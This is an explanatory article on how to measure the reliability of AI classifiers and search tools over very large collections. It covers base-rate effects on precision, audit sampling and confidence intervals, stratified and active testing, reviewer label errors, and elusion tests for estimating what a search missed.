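# How to tell whether narrow AI is reliable when it sorts or searches more data than people can check

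## What does it mean for a tool to be reliable when nobody can check all its answers?

Narrow AI is software that does one kind of task, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour or whether an email bears on a lawsuit. Scientists, lawyers and companies run such tools over collections of millions or billions of items, more than their staff could read. Some tools are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Others are general language models with a written instruction to sort text into categories. Every item gets a label, and some of the labels are wrong. People can estimate how many are wrong, and in which direction, without checking the whole collection. Medical statisticians have long worked on much the same problem, such as how to measure the accuracy of a blood test when doctors cannot biopsy everyone, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

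Some jobs call for a label on every item. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) drew about 1.1 million conversations at random, took one message from each, and had language models sort the messages by topic, by whether they concerned paid work, and by whether the user was asking for information, getting a task done or expressing a view or feeling. About 49% were labeled as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. The study was meant to estimate these percentages, so the label on any single message matters little. With a random sample that large, the sampling error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so most of the remaining doubt is about whether the labels are right.

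Other jobs are searches, where nearly everything in the collection is irrelevant. The Euclid space telescope photographs galaxies, and very few of them are strong gravitational lenses. In a strong lens, the mass of a galaxy in front bends the light of one behind it, so the one behind appears several times. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how neural networks scored 68 million objects to find these lenses. Single items matter a great deal in this search because astronomers go on to study each lens.

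### Why nobody checks everything

The Euclid team estimated that specialists could plausibly grade around 10,000 objects, or one in 6,800 (in the end they looked at over 30,000). When the number of items is the only obstacle, a fairly simple remedy is to draw an audit sample, a set of items picked at random from the real collection. Each item is given a reference label, which is the answer that counts as correct when scoring the tool and is usually a human judgement. The error rate in the sample then estimates the error rate in the whole collection, within a margin (the confidence interval) that depends on the size of the sample.

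Often, though, even a single check takes a lot of work. Astronomers can confirm a lens by spectroscopy, spreading its light out by wavelength. In *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine E*, a paper on an earlier trial run, Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2025) expected Euclid to find about 100,000 lenses and a planned spectroscopic survey to confirm perhaps 10,000 lens systems. Most lenses will therefore only get a grade from experts who look at the picture, which also takes a lot of work. According to *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (2026), an average of ten specialists, from a group of 67, graded each candidate that reached the final stage. At that rate, 10,000 candidates would require 100,000 judgements.

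Medicine has the most experience with this problem. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating medical tests when the gold standard, a reference that is never wrong, is missing for some or all patients. If some patients did get the gold standard, statisticians can work from those patients and correct for how doctors chose them. The correction matters because if people verify only the items a tool has flagged, they will never find a miss, and the tool will appear to find everything. Statisticians can also use a cheaper reference with known error rates and adjust the result for them.

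Spending more money does not always help, because some questions have no correct answer. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) warns that labels such as "work-related" involve interpretation, since one conversation can mix a job, a course and a private errand. Experts also disagree when they make such judgments. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a report on how the chatbot responds to users in distress, clinicians judged whether the model's replies were desirable, and their agreement ranged from 71% to 77%. A tool that agreed with one clinician three times in four would be doing about as well as a second clinician, and it is hard to see what a higher score would mean.

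Without a gold standard, people combine several fallible judgements. They can have a panel settle each case by consensus, or use a statistical model to estimate the correct answers from the pattern of agreement among several tests. Both methods give weaker evidence than a gold standard would. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues point to studies in which models with different assumptions about how the tests' errors are correlated all fitted the data well but gave different estimates of the tests' sensitivity.

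To protect privacy, no human was to read the users' messages, so Chatterji and colleagues tested their classification prompts against human judgement on public conversations from a collection called WildChat. This was sensible, but it introduced distribution shift, a difference between the data on which people test a tool and the data on which they use it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat is not a representative sample of ChatGPT users and leans towards heavy users. The error rate on WildChat applies to the private messages only if both are equally easy for the tool to classify, and nobody can check that directly without reading the private messages.

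### The four outcomes, and what people compute from them

An item is a positive if it truly belongs to the class people are searching for, and a negative if it doesn't. A yes-or-no tool can flag a positive (a true positive), flag a negative (a false positive, or false alarm), leave a positive unflagged (a false negative, or miss), or leave a negative unflagged (a true negative). All the usual measures are ratios based on the counts of these four outcomes.

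In an invented collection of ten million items, one in a thousand is a positive, or 10,000 in total. The tool flags 90% of the positives and leaves 99% of the non-positives unflagged, which sounds like good performance.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Non-positives | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| All | 108,900 | 9,891,100 | 10,000,000 |

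The measures come straight out of the counts.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that are positives | 0.1% |
| Recall (also sensitivity; astronomers call it completeness) | share of positives that the tool flags | 90% |
| Specificity | share of non-positives that the tool leaves unflagged | 99% |
| Precision (astronomers call it purity) | share of flagged items that are positives | 8.3% |
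| Accuracy | share of all items that the tool labels correctly | 99.0% |

So eleven out of twelve flagged items are wrongly flagged, even though the tool is right 99% of the time. Accuracy is nearly useless here, because a tool that flagged nothing would score higher. It would miss every positive but be right about all 9,990,000 non-positives, for an accuracy of 99.9%.

People do make the mistake of choosing a model by its accuracy alone. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) re-examines a benchmark in which language models screened about 4,500 scientific abstracts for a literature review. Human reviewers had marked 172 of the papers as relevant. One model scored 96.17% accuracy but found none of the 172. Another found 82 of them, with 281 false alarms, and scored only 91.80%.

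Which model is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Madeyski and colleagues suggest counting a missed paper as ten times as bad, which gives the idle model a penalty of 1,720 and the working one 1,181. The ratio is a judgement call, and they acknowledge that it varies with the kind of review. On these counts, the working model is better if a miss is more than about three and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That seems a reasonable assumption for a review that is supposed to gather all the evidence, but maybe not for a quick look round a subject.

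### The base-rate effect

The 8% surprises most people who meet it for the first time. It comes from the size of the two groups. The tool errs on only 1% of the non-positives, but there are 999 of them for every positive, and 1% of a huge group is more than 90% of a tiny one. In general:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Before the tool runs, the odds that a given item is a positive are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate (one minus specificity). Here that is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, so the odds rise to 90 to 999, or roughly 1 to 11. The flag is strong evidence, but positives are so rare that a flagged item is still probably a negative.

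A tool's precision depends on how common positives are in the collection. The same tool has a precision of 98.9% when half the items are positives, 90.9% when 10% are, 47.6% when 1% are, and 0.9% when 0.01% are. A precision figure therefore means little unless one knows which collection it came from. Developers like to test on sets with plenty of positives, since three positives, for example, are too few to measure recall. But precision on such a set will overstate the tool's precision on collections where positives are rarer.

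Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*. Eleven teams built tools to spot early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition doctors monitor because it occasionally turns into cancer. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the positives, the best tool had a precision of 32% on the full test set, where about 12% of the images were positives. The organisers then resampled the positives down to one per hundred normal images, which they considered closer to the clinic, and the same tool's precision fell to 3.5%. No team reached 4%. Given the 32%, the formula predicts about 3.3%, so almost all of the drop came from the lower prevalence and not from the tool getting worse at telling the images apart.

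A case from finance shows how such a fault can stay hidden. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, examined a rule that scans futures prices for sudden moves to detect economic announcements. The rule is a simple threshold, not AI, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Official calendars later showed which detections were real. On the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, where every candidate was a true announcement, none of the detections was false. On the first Fridays of the month, where 82% of the candidates were real, 9% of detections were false. On a broad set of business days, where about one candidate in ten was real, 81.7% were false. Averaging the precision from the first two sets would have predicted 95.5% precision on the third, but the actual figure was 18.3%.

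The rule had a scaling error that made it fire on more than a third of ordinary price windows. The Federal Reserve dates included no ordinary windows, so the error did not show up there. Huang and colleagues conclude that a test on a collection full of positives is close to no evidence about how a tool will do where positives are rare, which seems right for false alarms. They also hold that recall and the false-positive rate carry over from one collection to another even though precision does not. But in their own counts, recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve dates and only about two thirds on the other two sets. The formula predicted 17.7% for the hard set, close to the true figure, but it used the recall from that set. Recall and specificity carry over better than precision, but they still need to be checked on each new collection.

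The formula also gives the specificity a search needs. For half the flags in the ten-million-item collection to be right at 90% recall, the tool can wrongly flag at most 0.09% of the non-positives, about a tenth of its current rate. In the Euclid trial run, where a random pick had a 0.05% chance of being a lens, the astronomers asked for a false-positive rate of one in a thousand or lower. At exactly one in a thousand, even a tool that caught every lens would have a precision of only about a third.

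### Three claims that people make from the same output

Whether the tool in the ten-million-item collection is reliable depends on what somebody wants to conclude from its output.

Suppose someone wants to claim that a particular flagged item is a positive. The relevant number is precision, and at 8% the claim is probably false. But precision is an average over all the flagged items. If the tool also gives a calibrated confidence score (items scored 0.9 really are positives nine times in ten), some individual flags may deserve belief even though most do not. People can also check the flagged items themselves, since these make up only about 1% of the collection. Positives are about 80 times as common among them as in the whole collection, so the tool works well as a filter for human readers, even though a flag alone is not enough reason to believe that an item is a positive.

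An estimate of how many positives the collection holds can be accurate even when individual answers are wrong, as long as the false alarms and misses cancel out. Here they are far from cancelling out, since the tool flags 108,900 items, almost eleven times the true 10,000. The ratio of the tool's count to the true count always equals recall divided by precision, so it is easy to work out for real tools. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title as Chatterji and colleagues' paper, used data from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One of the researchers labelled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the tool's answers. For the "expressing" class, recall was 0.78 and precision 0.35, so the tool's count was a little over twice what it should have been. The researchers therefore treated that class's share of conversations as a noisy upper bound.

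If the error rates are known, arithmetic can remove the excess from a total, which can then be sound even if most of the flags behind it are wrong. But the rates have to be known very precisely. If the specificity in the ten-million-item collection is 98.9% instead of 99%, there are 9,990 more false alarms, about as many as there are positives altogether. OpenAI faced this problem when it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag more users than that whole group contains. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can have a significant impact on the figures.

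The claim that nothing important was missed is about the unflagged items, so checking the flagged ones cannot support it. Experts could go through all 108,900 flags, throw out every false alarm, and publish a list of 9,000 items without a single error. The other 1,000 positives would still be among the 9.9 million items that nobody has opened, at a rate of about one in 9,900 (the elusion rate). A random sample of a few hundred unopened items would most likely contain none of them. Whether any of the misses are important is a further difficulty, because misses are seldom a random selection of the positives. In the 2026 Euclid search, Holloway and colleagues expect the lenses they failed to find to be mostly the fainter or more ambiguous ones. That is tolerable for a catalogue of clear cases, but worse for anyone looking for unusual lenses.

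## How much can a random sample show about outputs nobody has read?

An audit sample works like an opinion poll, in that the luck of the draw will bring in somewhat too many errors or too few. How far off the estimate is likely to be depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the collection. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, give the standard formula for the expected squared error:

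(1 − n/N) × S² / n

Here n is the number of items in the sample, N is the number in the collection, and S² measures how much the items vary. For answers that are either right or wrong, S² is almost exactly p(1 − p), where p is the error rate. The size of the collection enters the formula only through n/N, the fraction that people have read. With a sample of 1,000, the factor in brackets is 0.9 for a collection of 10,000 items and 0.9999 for one of ten million. So if a tool gets 10% of items wrong, the sample gives its error rate to within about 1.8 percentage points in the small collection and 1.9 in the large one, and the margin would still be 1.9 for a billion items.

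Those margins come from the usual 95% confidence interval, which is based on the binomial distribution:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If people drew many random samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

All of this holds only if the draw is random. In *Active Evaluation of Classifiers on Large Datasets*, Katariya, Iyer and Sarawagi describe a search company's typical test of a tool that recognises homepages, in which editors pick some web pages by hand and label them. The paper argues that the web is too varied for anyone to pick a small representative set. Nobody can calculate a margin of error for such a set either, because nobody knows each page's chance of being picked.

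### When the sample contains few errors or none

The formula for the interval is unreliable when errors are rare. If reviewers find three errors in 1,500 items, it gives a range from −0.03% to 0.43%, even though an error rate cannot be negative. If they find none, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if the sample proved that the tool makes no errors.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval avoids this by working directly with the probabilities of the counts. If a sample of 1,500 items contains three errors, the upper limit is the error rate at which such a sample would have only a 2.5% chance of containing three errors or fewer. The lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing three or more. The interval runs from 0.04% to 0.58%, or from about 4,000 to 58,000 errors in a collection of ten million.

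When reviewers find no errors in a random sample of n items, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n correct items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The exact two-sided interval has a higher upper limit, about 3.7/n, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After 1,500 items without an error, the rate could still be as high as 0.2%, which would mean 20,000 errors in ten million items.

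Twenty thousand is twice the number of positives in the previous section's invented collection. If a tool flagged nothing in that collection, it would miss every positive, yet about 22% of random samples of 1,500 items would contain no errors. Reviewers would need to read 300,000 items without finding an error to lower the limit to 100 errors in ten million.

Subgroups have the same problem on a smaller scale. If 2% of a collection is in Swahili, a sample of 1,500 will contain about 30 Swahili items. Even if the tool got all 30 right, its error rate on Swahili could be nearly 10%.

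### Why a plain sample fails for rare classes

A random sample of 1,000 items from the ten-million-item collection contains one positive on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. One positive is too few to estimate recall. With a hundred positives, a recall estimate of 90% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, but finding that many by random sampling would mean labeling around 100,000 items. Precision is not much easier to estimate, because the tool flags only about 1% of the collection and a random sample of 1,000 would include about eleven flagged items.

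Drawing the sample from the flagged items alone solves the problem for precision, and it takes no extra work because the tool has already listed them. At the true precision of 8.3%, a random sample of 400 of the 108,900 flagged items gives an estimate to within about 2.7 percentage points. Collecting 400 flagged items by sampling the whole collection would take nearly 37,000 labels.

### Using the tool's output to decide what to read

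Sampling the flagged and unflagged items separately is an example of stratified sampling. People divide the collection into groups (strata), draw at random within each, and combine the results according to the size of each group:

overall error rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the collection) × (error rate in the group's sample)

Sampling each group separately works better than a plain sample when the items within a group are alike. If the tool were right about everything in one group and wrong about everything in another, a single label from each would give the exact answer. Real groups are never that uniform, but a tool's confidence score often separates easy items from hard ones fairly well.

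People also have to decide how many items to label in each group. Proportional allocation gives each group labels in proportion to its size. Neyman allocation multiplies the group's size by the standard deviation of its outcomes, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share the tool got right, and assigns labels in proportion to the result. Among groups of equal size, more labels go to those where the tool is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In an invented example, a tool has sorted ten million messages by topic and reviewers can label 1,000.

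| Tool's confidence | Messages | True error rate | Labels, proportional | Labels, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000,000 | 2% | 800 | 568 |
| Medium | 1,500,000 | 20% | 150 | 305 |
| Low | 500,000 | 50% | 50 | 127 |

The overall error rate is 7.1%. With 1,000 labels, a plain random sample estimates it to within 1.6 percentage points, proportional allocation to within 1.4, and Neyman allocation to within 1.2. Neyman allocation needs only about 590 labels to match the precision of the plain sample.

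Neyman allocation requires a guess at each group's error rate before anyone has labelled anything, and a bad guess widens the margin of error. If the reviewers trust the high-confidence group too much and give it only 100 labels, with 600 for the medium group and 300 for the low one, the margin grows to about 2.3 points, which is worse than with no groups at all. Proportional allocation is safer because, in a large collection, it does no worse on average than a plain random sample, however poor the grouping.

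Fogliato and colleagues tested these methods at scale in a paper for the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision. They hid most of the labels in labeled image collections and compared ways of estimating a classifier's accuracy from the rest. They used confidence scores to sort the images into ten groups by how likely the classifier was to be right. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, stratified sampling matched the precision of a plain sample with about a tenth of the labels. On Stanford Cars it needed about a fifth. On Dmlab Frames, a set of images from a simulated 3D world, it saved no labels because the scores for right and wrong answers mostly overlapped.

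They also found that Neyman allocation did worse than plain sampling on some tasks. On one photograph collection, it gave too few labels to the items the classifier was most confident about, where the classifier still made a fair number of mistakes. They advise always stratifying, with proportional allocation as the default and Neyman allocation only when the scores are well calibrated. Nobody can count on a tenfold saving in advance, because it depends on how well the scores predict errors, and the scores may do that badly on unfamiliar data.

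### Weighting items by their chance of selection

Once reviewers sample some groups more heavily than others, they can no longer simply count up the results. *Constructing a golden sample for evaluations*, a practical guide to building test sets, gives the example of a tool that picks out papers that use data from the James Webb Space Telescope. The real collection may have one such paper for every 20 others, while the test set has 50 for every 150 others. Comparing false alarms with misses straight from the test set would understate the false alarms by a factor of about 6.7.

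The remedy is to divide each result by the item's probability of entering the sample, which is called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. If reviewers label 400 of the 108,900 flagged items, each one had a 1 in 272 chance of selection and so stands for 272 items. If they also label 1,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged items, each of those stands for about 9,900. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that a stratified estimate of this kind is right on average however the items are grouped and the labels are divided among the groups, provided that every group gets at least one label. A bad confidence score therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

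An estimate that is right on average can still be useless in a particular case. The true number of misses here is 1,000, but about 90% of the time those 1,000 unflagged items will contain no missed positive, and the estimate will be zero. Most of the rest of the time they will contain one, and the estimate will be about 9,900. Measuring what a search has missed takes larger samples or cleverer sampling designs. The telescope guide suggests about 30 items per group, which is too few for a large unflagged group, since 30 correct items are still consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%.

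Importance sampling does without groups and gives every item its own chance of selection. In one scheme in Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo's *DeepSample* (2024), the chance is proportional to one minus the tool's confidence, so reviewers mostly see doubtful items. The estimated error rate is

(1 / nN) × sum of (z / π)

where z is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and π is the item's chance of selection at each draw. An item with ten times the average chance counts for a tenth as much. Reviewers also turn up more errors this way, which helps developers who want to fix the tool. The danger is an item on which the tool is confident and wrong. If its chance was a hundredth of the average and it gets drawn anyway, it counts a hundredfold, and in a sample of 1,000 it adds ten points to the estimated error rate all by itself.

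Active testing uses a second model to predict where the tool is likely to fail, and reviewers label more of those items. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tried this on language models that sorted short texts, for example into positive and negative film reviews. With the same number of labels, the estimate's error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with plain random sampling. The second model could be a tenth of the size of the one being tested. Berrada and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the method's error from a single run, but intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time.

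When Liu and colleagues applied item-by-item weights to models that write out their answers, the estimates were no better than those from plain sampling. The second model was often confident on items where the tool was not, so a few items got very large weights and dominated the result. They returned to sampling by group, using an approximate Neyman allocation based on how consistently the second model answered each question. This reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 28%, with an average of 22.9%.

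For extremely rare classes, more elaborate methods may be worthwhile. Marchant (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, developed a form of importance sampling for classes as rare as one in a million, which adjusts the chances of selection as labels come in. In most audits, though, the largest gain comes from simply sampling the flagged pile instead of the whole collection. Drawing 400 items instead of 37,000 saves far more work than any later refinement.

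### When the checkers are wrong

We have so far assumed that the reference labels are correct. Berrada and colleagues found one conspicuous failure of active testing, on a collection of film-review sentences, and traced it to wrong labels. They looked at the 45 sentences where the model under test had put the least probability on the official label, and found that the label was wrong in 75% of them. Active testing worked again after they removed the worst of the doubtful sentences.

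Even a small rate of reviewer error can swamp the measurement of a good tool. Suppose a tool errs on 1% of yes-or-no questions and the reviewer on 3%, independently of each other. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 3.9%

The tool's error rate looks almost four times as high as it is, because three quarters of the disagreements are the reviewer's mistakes. A larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong estimate. People can correct for the reviewer's mistakes, but only if they know the reviewer's error rate accurately. If they believed it was 2.5%, they would estimate the tool's at 1.5%.

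The effect is much worse for rare classes. A reviewer who wrongly marks 3% of non-positives as positives will report about 30 misses in a sample of 1,000 unflagged items. Scaling up that result gives an estimate of nearly 300,000 missed positives in a collection that has only 10,000 positives.

Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the tool's 1% of errors all fall among the reviewer's 3%, the two disagree only on the 2% of items where the tool is right, so the comparison reveals none of the tool's errors. This can easily happen when a tool has learned from labels made by the same sort of people who later check it. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found signs of this in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. On wrongly labelled test items, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less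 often.

That study is the best-known measurement of errors in reference labels. It covered ten public test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm used a trained model's predictions to flag implausible labels, and five online workers checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they checked only a sample. The workers confirmed that about half of the flagged labels they checked were wrong, which put the average error rate across the ten sets at 3.3% or more. The rate was about 6% for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers.

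For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked all 50,000 images of the same ImageNet test set from scratch. They found about 12% of the original labels wrong, twice the earlier figure. Different rules for what counts as wrong may explain part of the gap. But Northcutt and colleagues had people check only the labels that an algorithm had flagged, so they could not find wrong labels that matched the algorithm's output, and they presented their figure as a lower bound.

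Reference labels are more likely to be wrong where good tools seem to fail. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet and looked at the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong according to the original labels. Under the new annotation, 61% of those labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% overall. Only 11% of the images were clearly hard, meaning that they had one labelled object and a correct label, and no classifier named anything in the picture. When a strong tool contradicts a reference label, someone should recheck the label before counting an error against the tool.

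Relabelling does not always settle whether a label is right. Guo compared the new annotation with an earlier full relabelling by other people, and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. Some of the disagreements may have no right answer, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun.

### How people miss rare things

Reviewers also miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that drew attention to this, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

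*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were about as good at telling targets from other things when targets were rare as when they were common, but they became much more reluctant to report one. Professional radiologists and baggage screeners showed no reliable difference from beginners. Small studies with striking results seem to have been more likely to be published, so the average effect may be too large, but nearly every study found an effect in the same direction.

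If the reviewer in an audit overlooks 30% of positives, the tool's measured precision drops from 8.3% to 5.8%, because the reviewer counts some correct flags as false alarms. The reviewer also overlooks some positives among the unflagged items, so the audit undercounts the tool's misses.

Auditors may not behave like the people in these experiments. The effect was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, and auditors seldom learn that, because their own label is the reference. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to cover more borderline cases. A reviewer reading thousands of irrelevant documents might likewise start marking more borderline ones as relevant, which would inflate the count of misses. An audit should therefore measure its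 reviewers' errors, which could lean either way.

Most remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of pictures with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also led to more false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered 50 known targets among 250 ordinary pictures, and people found more of the real targets. The benefit was greater for targets that resembled the known ones. When people searched for both a T and an O, and most of the known targets were of one letter, they improved more at finding that letter.

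These results suggest giving reviewers flagged and unflagged items in one shuffled pile, which takes little extra effort and lets them see positives more often than they would in a plain sample. In the invented collection, a pile of 400 flagged and 600 unflagged items would contain about 33 positives, compared with one in a plain sample of 1,000. At about 3%, positives would still be rare enough for the effect to occur, but it should be weaker.

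Reviewers should not see the tool's answer until they have written down their own. Volkov and colleagues report that when a language model disagreed with trained annotators on difficult images, the annotators accepted its answer, wholly or in part, about half the time. The model was probably often right, but Volkov and colleagues also warn that model predictions may influence people's decisions.

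### Double review and adjudication

The usual way to reduce reviewer error is to have two people label every item independently and a third settle their disagreements. If each of them errs on 3% of yes-or-no questions, the first two disagree on 5.8% of items and are both wrong on 0.09%. After the third person settles the disagreements, about 0.26% of the labels are wrong. A tool with a true error rate of 1% then appears to be wrong about 1.3% of the time, compared with 3.9% if one person labels each item. This takes just over two readings per item, and for a good tool it is usually a better use of reviewers' time than doubling the sample.

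The calculation assumes that the three people make their mistakes independently. Majority votes remove random slips but not misunderstandings that everybody shares. One photograph in ImageNet was labeled as a Saharan horned viper, which looks almost exactly like the American sidewinder to non-experts. Volkov and colleagues corrected the label by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Votes from ten more non-experts would probably not have corrected it. For rare targets, Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

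To save money, people sometimes let one reviewer label everything and send only the disagreements with the tool to a second reviewer. The second reviewer can correct cases where the first wrongly marked the tool as mistaken, but never sees the errors that the tool and the first reviewer share, so the tool looks more accurate than it is. The second reviewer should therefore also check a random share of the items on which the tool and the first reviewer agree, weighted like any other group in a stratified sample.

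Letting reviewers say they are unsure also helps. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), three experts graded 196 cases as "no", "maybe" or "clearly". An expert's grade matched the panel's average 83% of the time, though that average included the expert's own grade. Every mismatch was between "maybe" and either "no" or "clearly". If the experts could only have answered yes or no, these doubtful cases would have looked like firm contradictions.

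### What no sample can show

Even a perfectly labelled sample gives only an average for a group of items. Someone who has to act on one item, such as a doctor with one scan, must either have that item checked or rely on the group's average.

Random samples also usually miss errors that are very rare but very harmful. Suppose a tool makes a disastrous error on one item in a million, and each does as much harm as 100,000 ordinary errors. Ten million items would contain ten disasters, which would do about ten times as much harm as the tool's 100,900 ordinary errors. A random sample of 1,500 has a 0.15% chance of including even one disaster. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, reviewers would need to read about three million items. They can do better if they know what to search for, but not if the harmful errors are of a kind nobody has thought of, or if someone has hidden them on purpose.

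## How can anyone tell what a search has missed?

Lawyers and medical researchers have worked on this question the longest. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, and a large company may have to look for them among millions of emails. A systematic review gathers all the research on one question, such as how accurate a blood test is, and reviewers may sort through thousands of abstracts to find the few dozen studies that qualify. Both groups now use software to decide which documents nobody will read. Lawyers call this technology-assisted review.

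### How a ranked review proceeds

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Reviewers start with at least one relevant document and one irrelevant one. A classifier learns from these and ranks the unread documents by how likely they are to be relevant. The reviewers read and label the top few, then the classifier retrains on every label so far and ranks the remaining documents again. Most of the relevant documents turn up early, and after a while the reviewers see hardly any. At some point they stop and treat everything unread as irrelevant.

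According to Bron and colleagues, the best systems can bring up every relevant document after people have read 5% to 40% of a collection. Researchers know this only from past reviews in which people had read everything. For *When to stop reviewing* (2026), Kempny, Annac and colleagues used ASReview, one such system, to run 35,000 simulated screenings of five past reviews. Finding every relevant study required reading an average of 2.9% of the collection in one review and 76.9% in another. People starting a new review don't know how much they will need to read, so they need a rule for when to stop and some way to check for relevant documents they missed by stopping.

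### The elusion test

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that checking the items a tool flagged, however many, cannot put any useful limit on the number it missed. A second collection could be identical to the first except that every unflagged item is one the tool should have flagged. Someone who reads only the flagged items would see the same thing in both collections, so any limit they set must be high enough to cover the whole unflagged pile.

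In an elusion test, reviewers draw a random sample from the unflagged items and count the positives in it. They multiply the share of positives by the number of unflagged items to estimate the misses, and then:

estimated recall = positives found / (positives found + estimated misses)

In the invented collection of ten million items, the tool found 9,000 positives and missed 1,000, which are among the 9,891,100 unflagged items. A sample of 3,000 unflagged items will contain none of the missed positives about three times in four, and the estimated recall is then 100%. But at 95% confidence, a sample with no positives is also consistent with an elusion rate (the share of unflagged items that are positive) as high as 0.1%, or nearly 9,900 misses, so recall could be as low as about 48%.

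To guarantee that the tool's recall is at least 80%, reviewers would have to read about 13,200 unflagged items and find no positives. They would probably find at least one, because a sample of that size has a nearly three-in-four chance of including one of the 1,000 positives the tool missed. A single find lowers the guarantee to about 72%. Even though the tool's true recall is 90%, reviewers would have to read about 63,000 items to have a four-in-five chance of proving that it is at least 80%.

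Cleverer sampling cannot reduce these numbers much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a minimum number of items that any audit must check if it has to work wherever the misses are. For the 80% guarantee, that minimum is about 4,000 items on average, even if the tool has missed nothing and the auditors choose each item based on what they have read so far. Auditors can check fewer only if they assume something about where the misses are, for example that most of them scored just below the tool's threshold.

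The elusion rate is easy to misread on its own. Here it is 0.01%, but even a tool that flagged nothing would have a rate of only 0.1%, the prevalence in the whole collection. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) similarly point out in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* that if 2% of the unread documents are relevant, the number missed depends on how many documents are unread.

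Reviewer error can also make the estimated recall far too low. If the reviewer wrongly marks 0.5% of negatives as positives, a sample of 3,000 yields about 15 false finds, and the estimate drops to about 15%. The same test of the same tool can therefore give 100% or 15% when the true recall is 90%. Having a second person check every find would remove most of this error, and checking about 15 finds takes little work.

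Positives that the reviewer overlooks are harder to deal with, because nobody checks them again. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if the reviewer is known to catch at least 70% of positives, for example, dividing the upper limit on the elusion rate by 0.7 keeps the guarantee valid. For the sample of 3,000 in which the reviewer found no positives, this adjustment lowers the guaranteed recall from 48% to 39%.

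When the flagged pile is too big to read, reviewers must also estimate how many of its items are relevant. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's worked example, a tool flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers read 300 unflagged sentences and find nothing relevant, so they estimate the tool missed at most 853. They read 500 flagged sentences and find 100 relevant, so they estimate it found at least 4,983. Recall is therefore at least 85.3%, with 95% confidence. One relevant sentence among the 300 would have lowered that minimum to 79%, and two would have lowered it to 75%. A few hundred labels are much more informative here than in the ten-million-item collection because relevant sentences are much more common.

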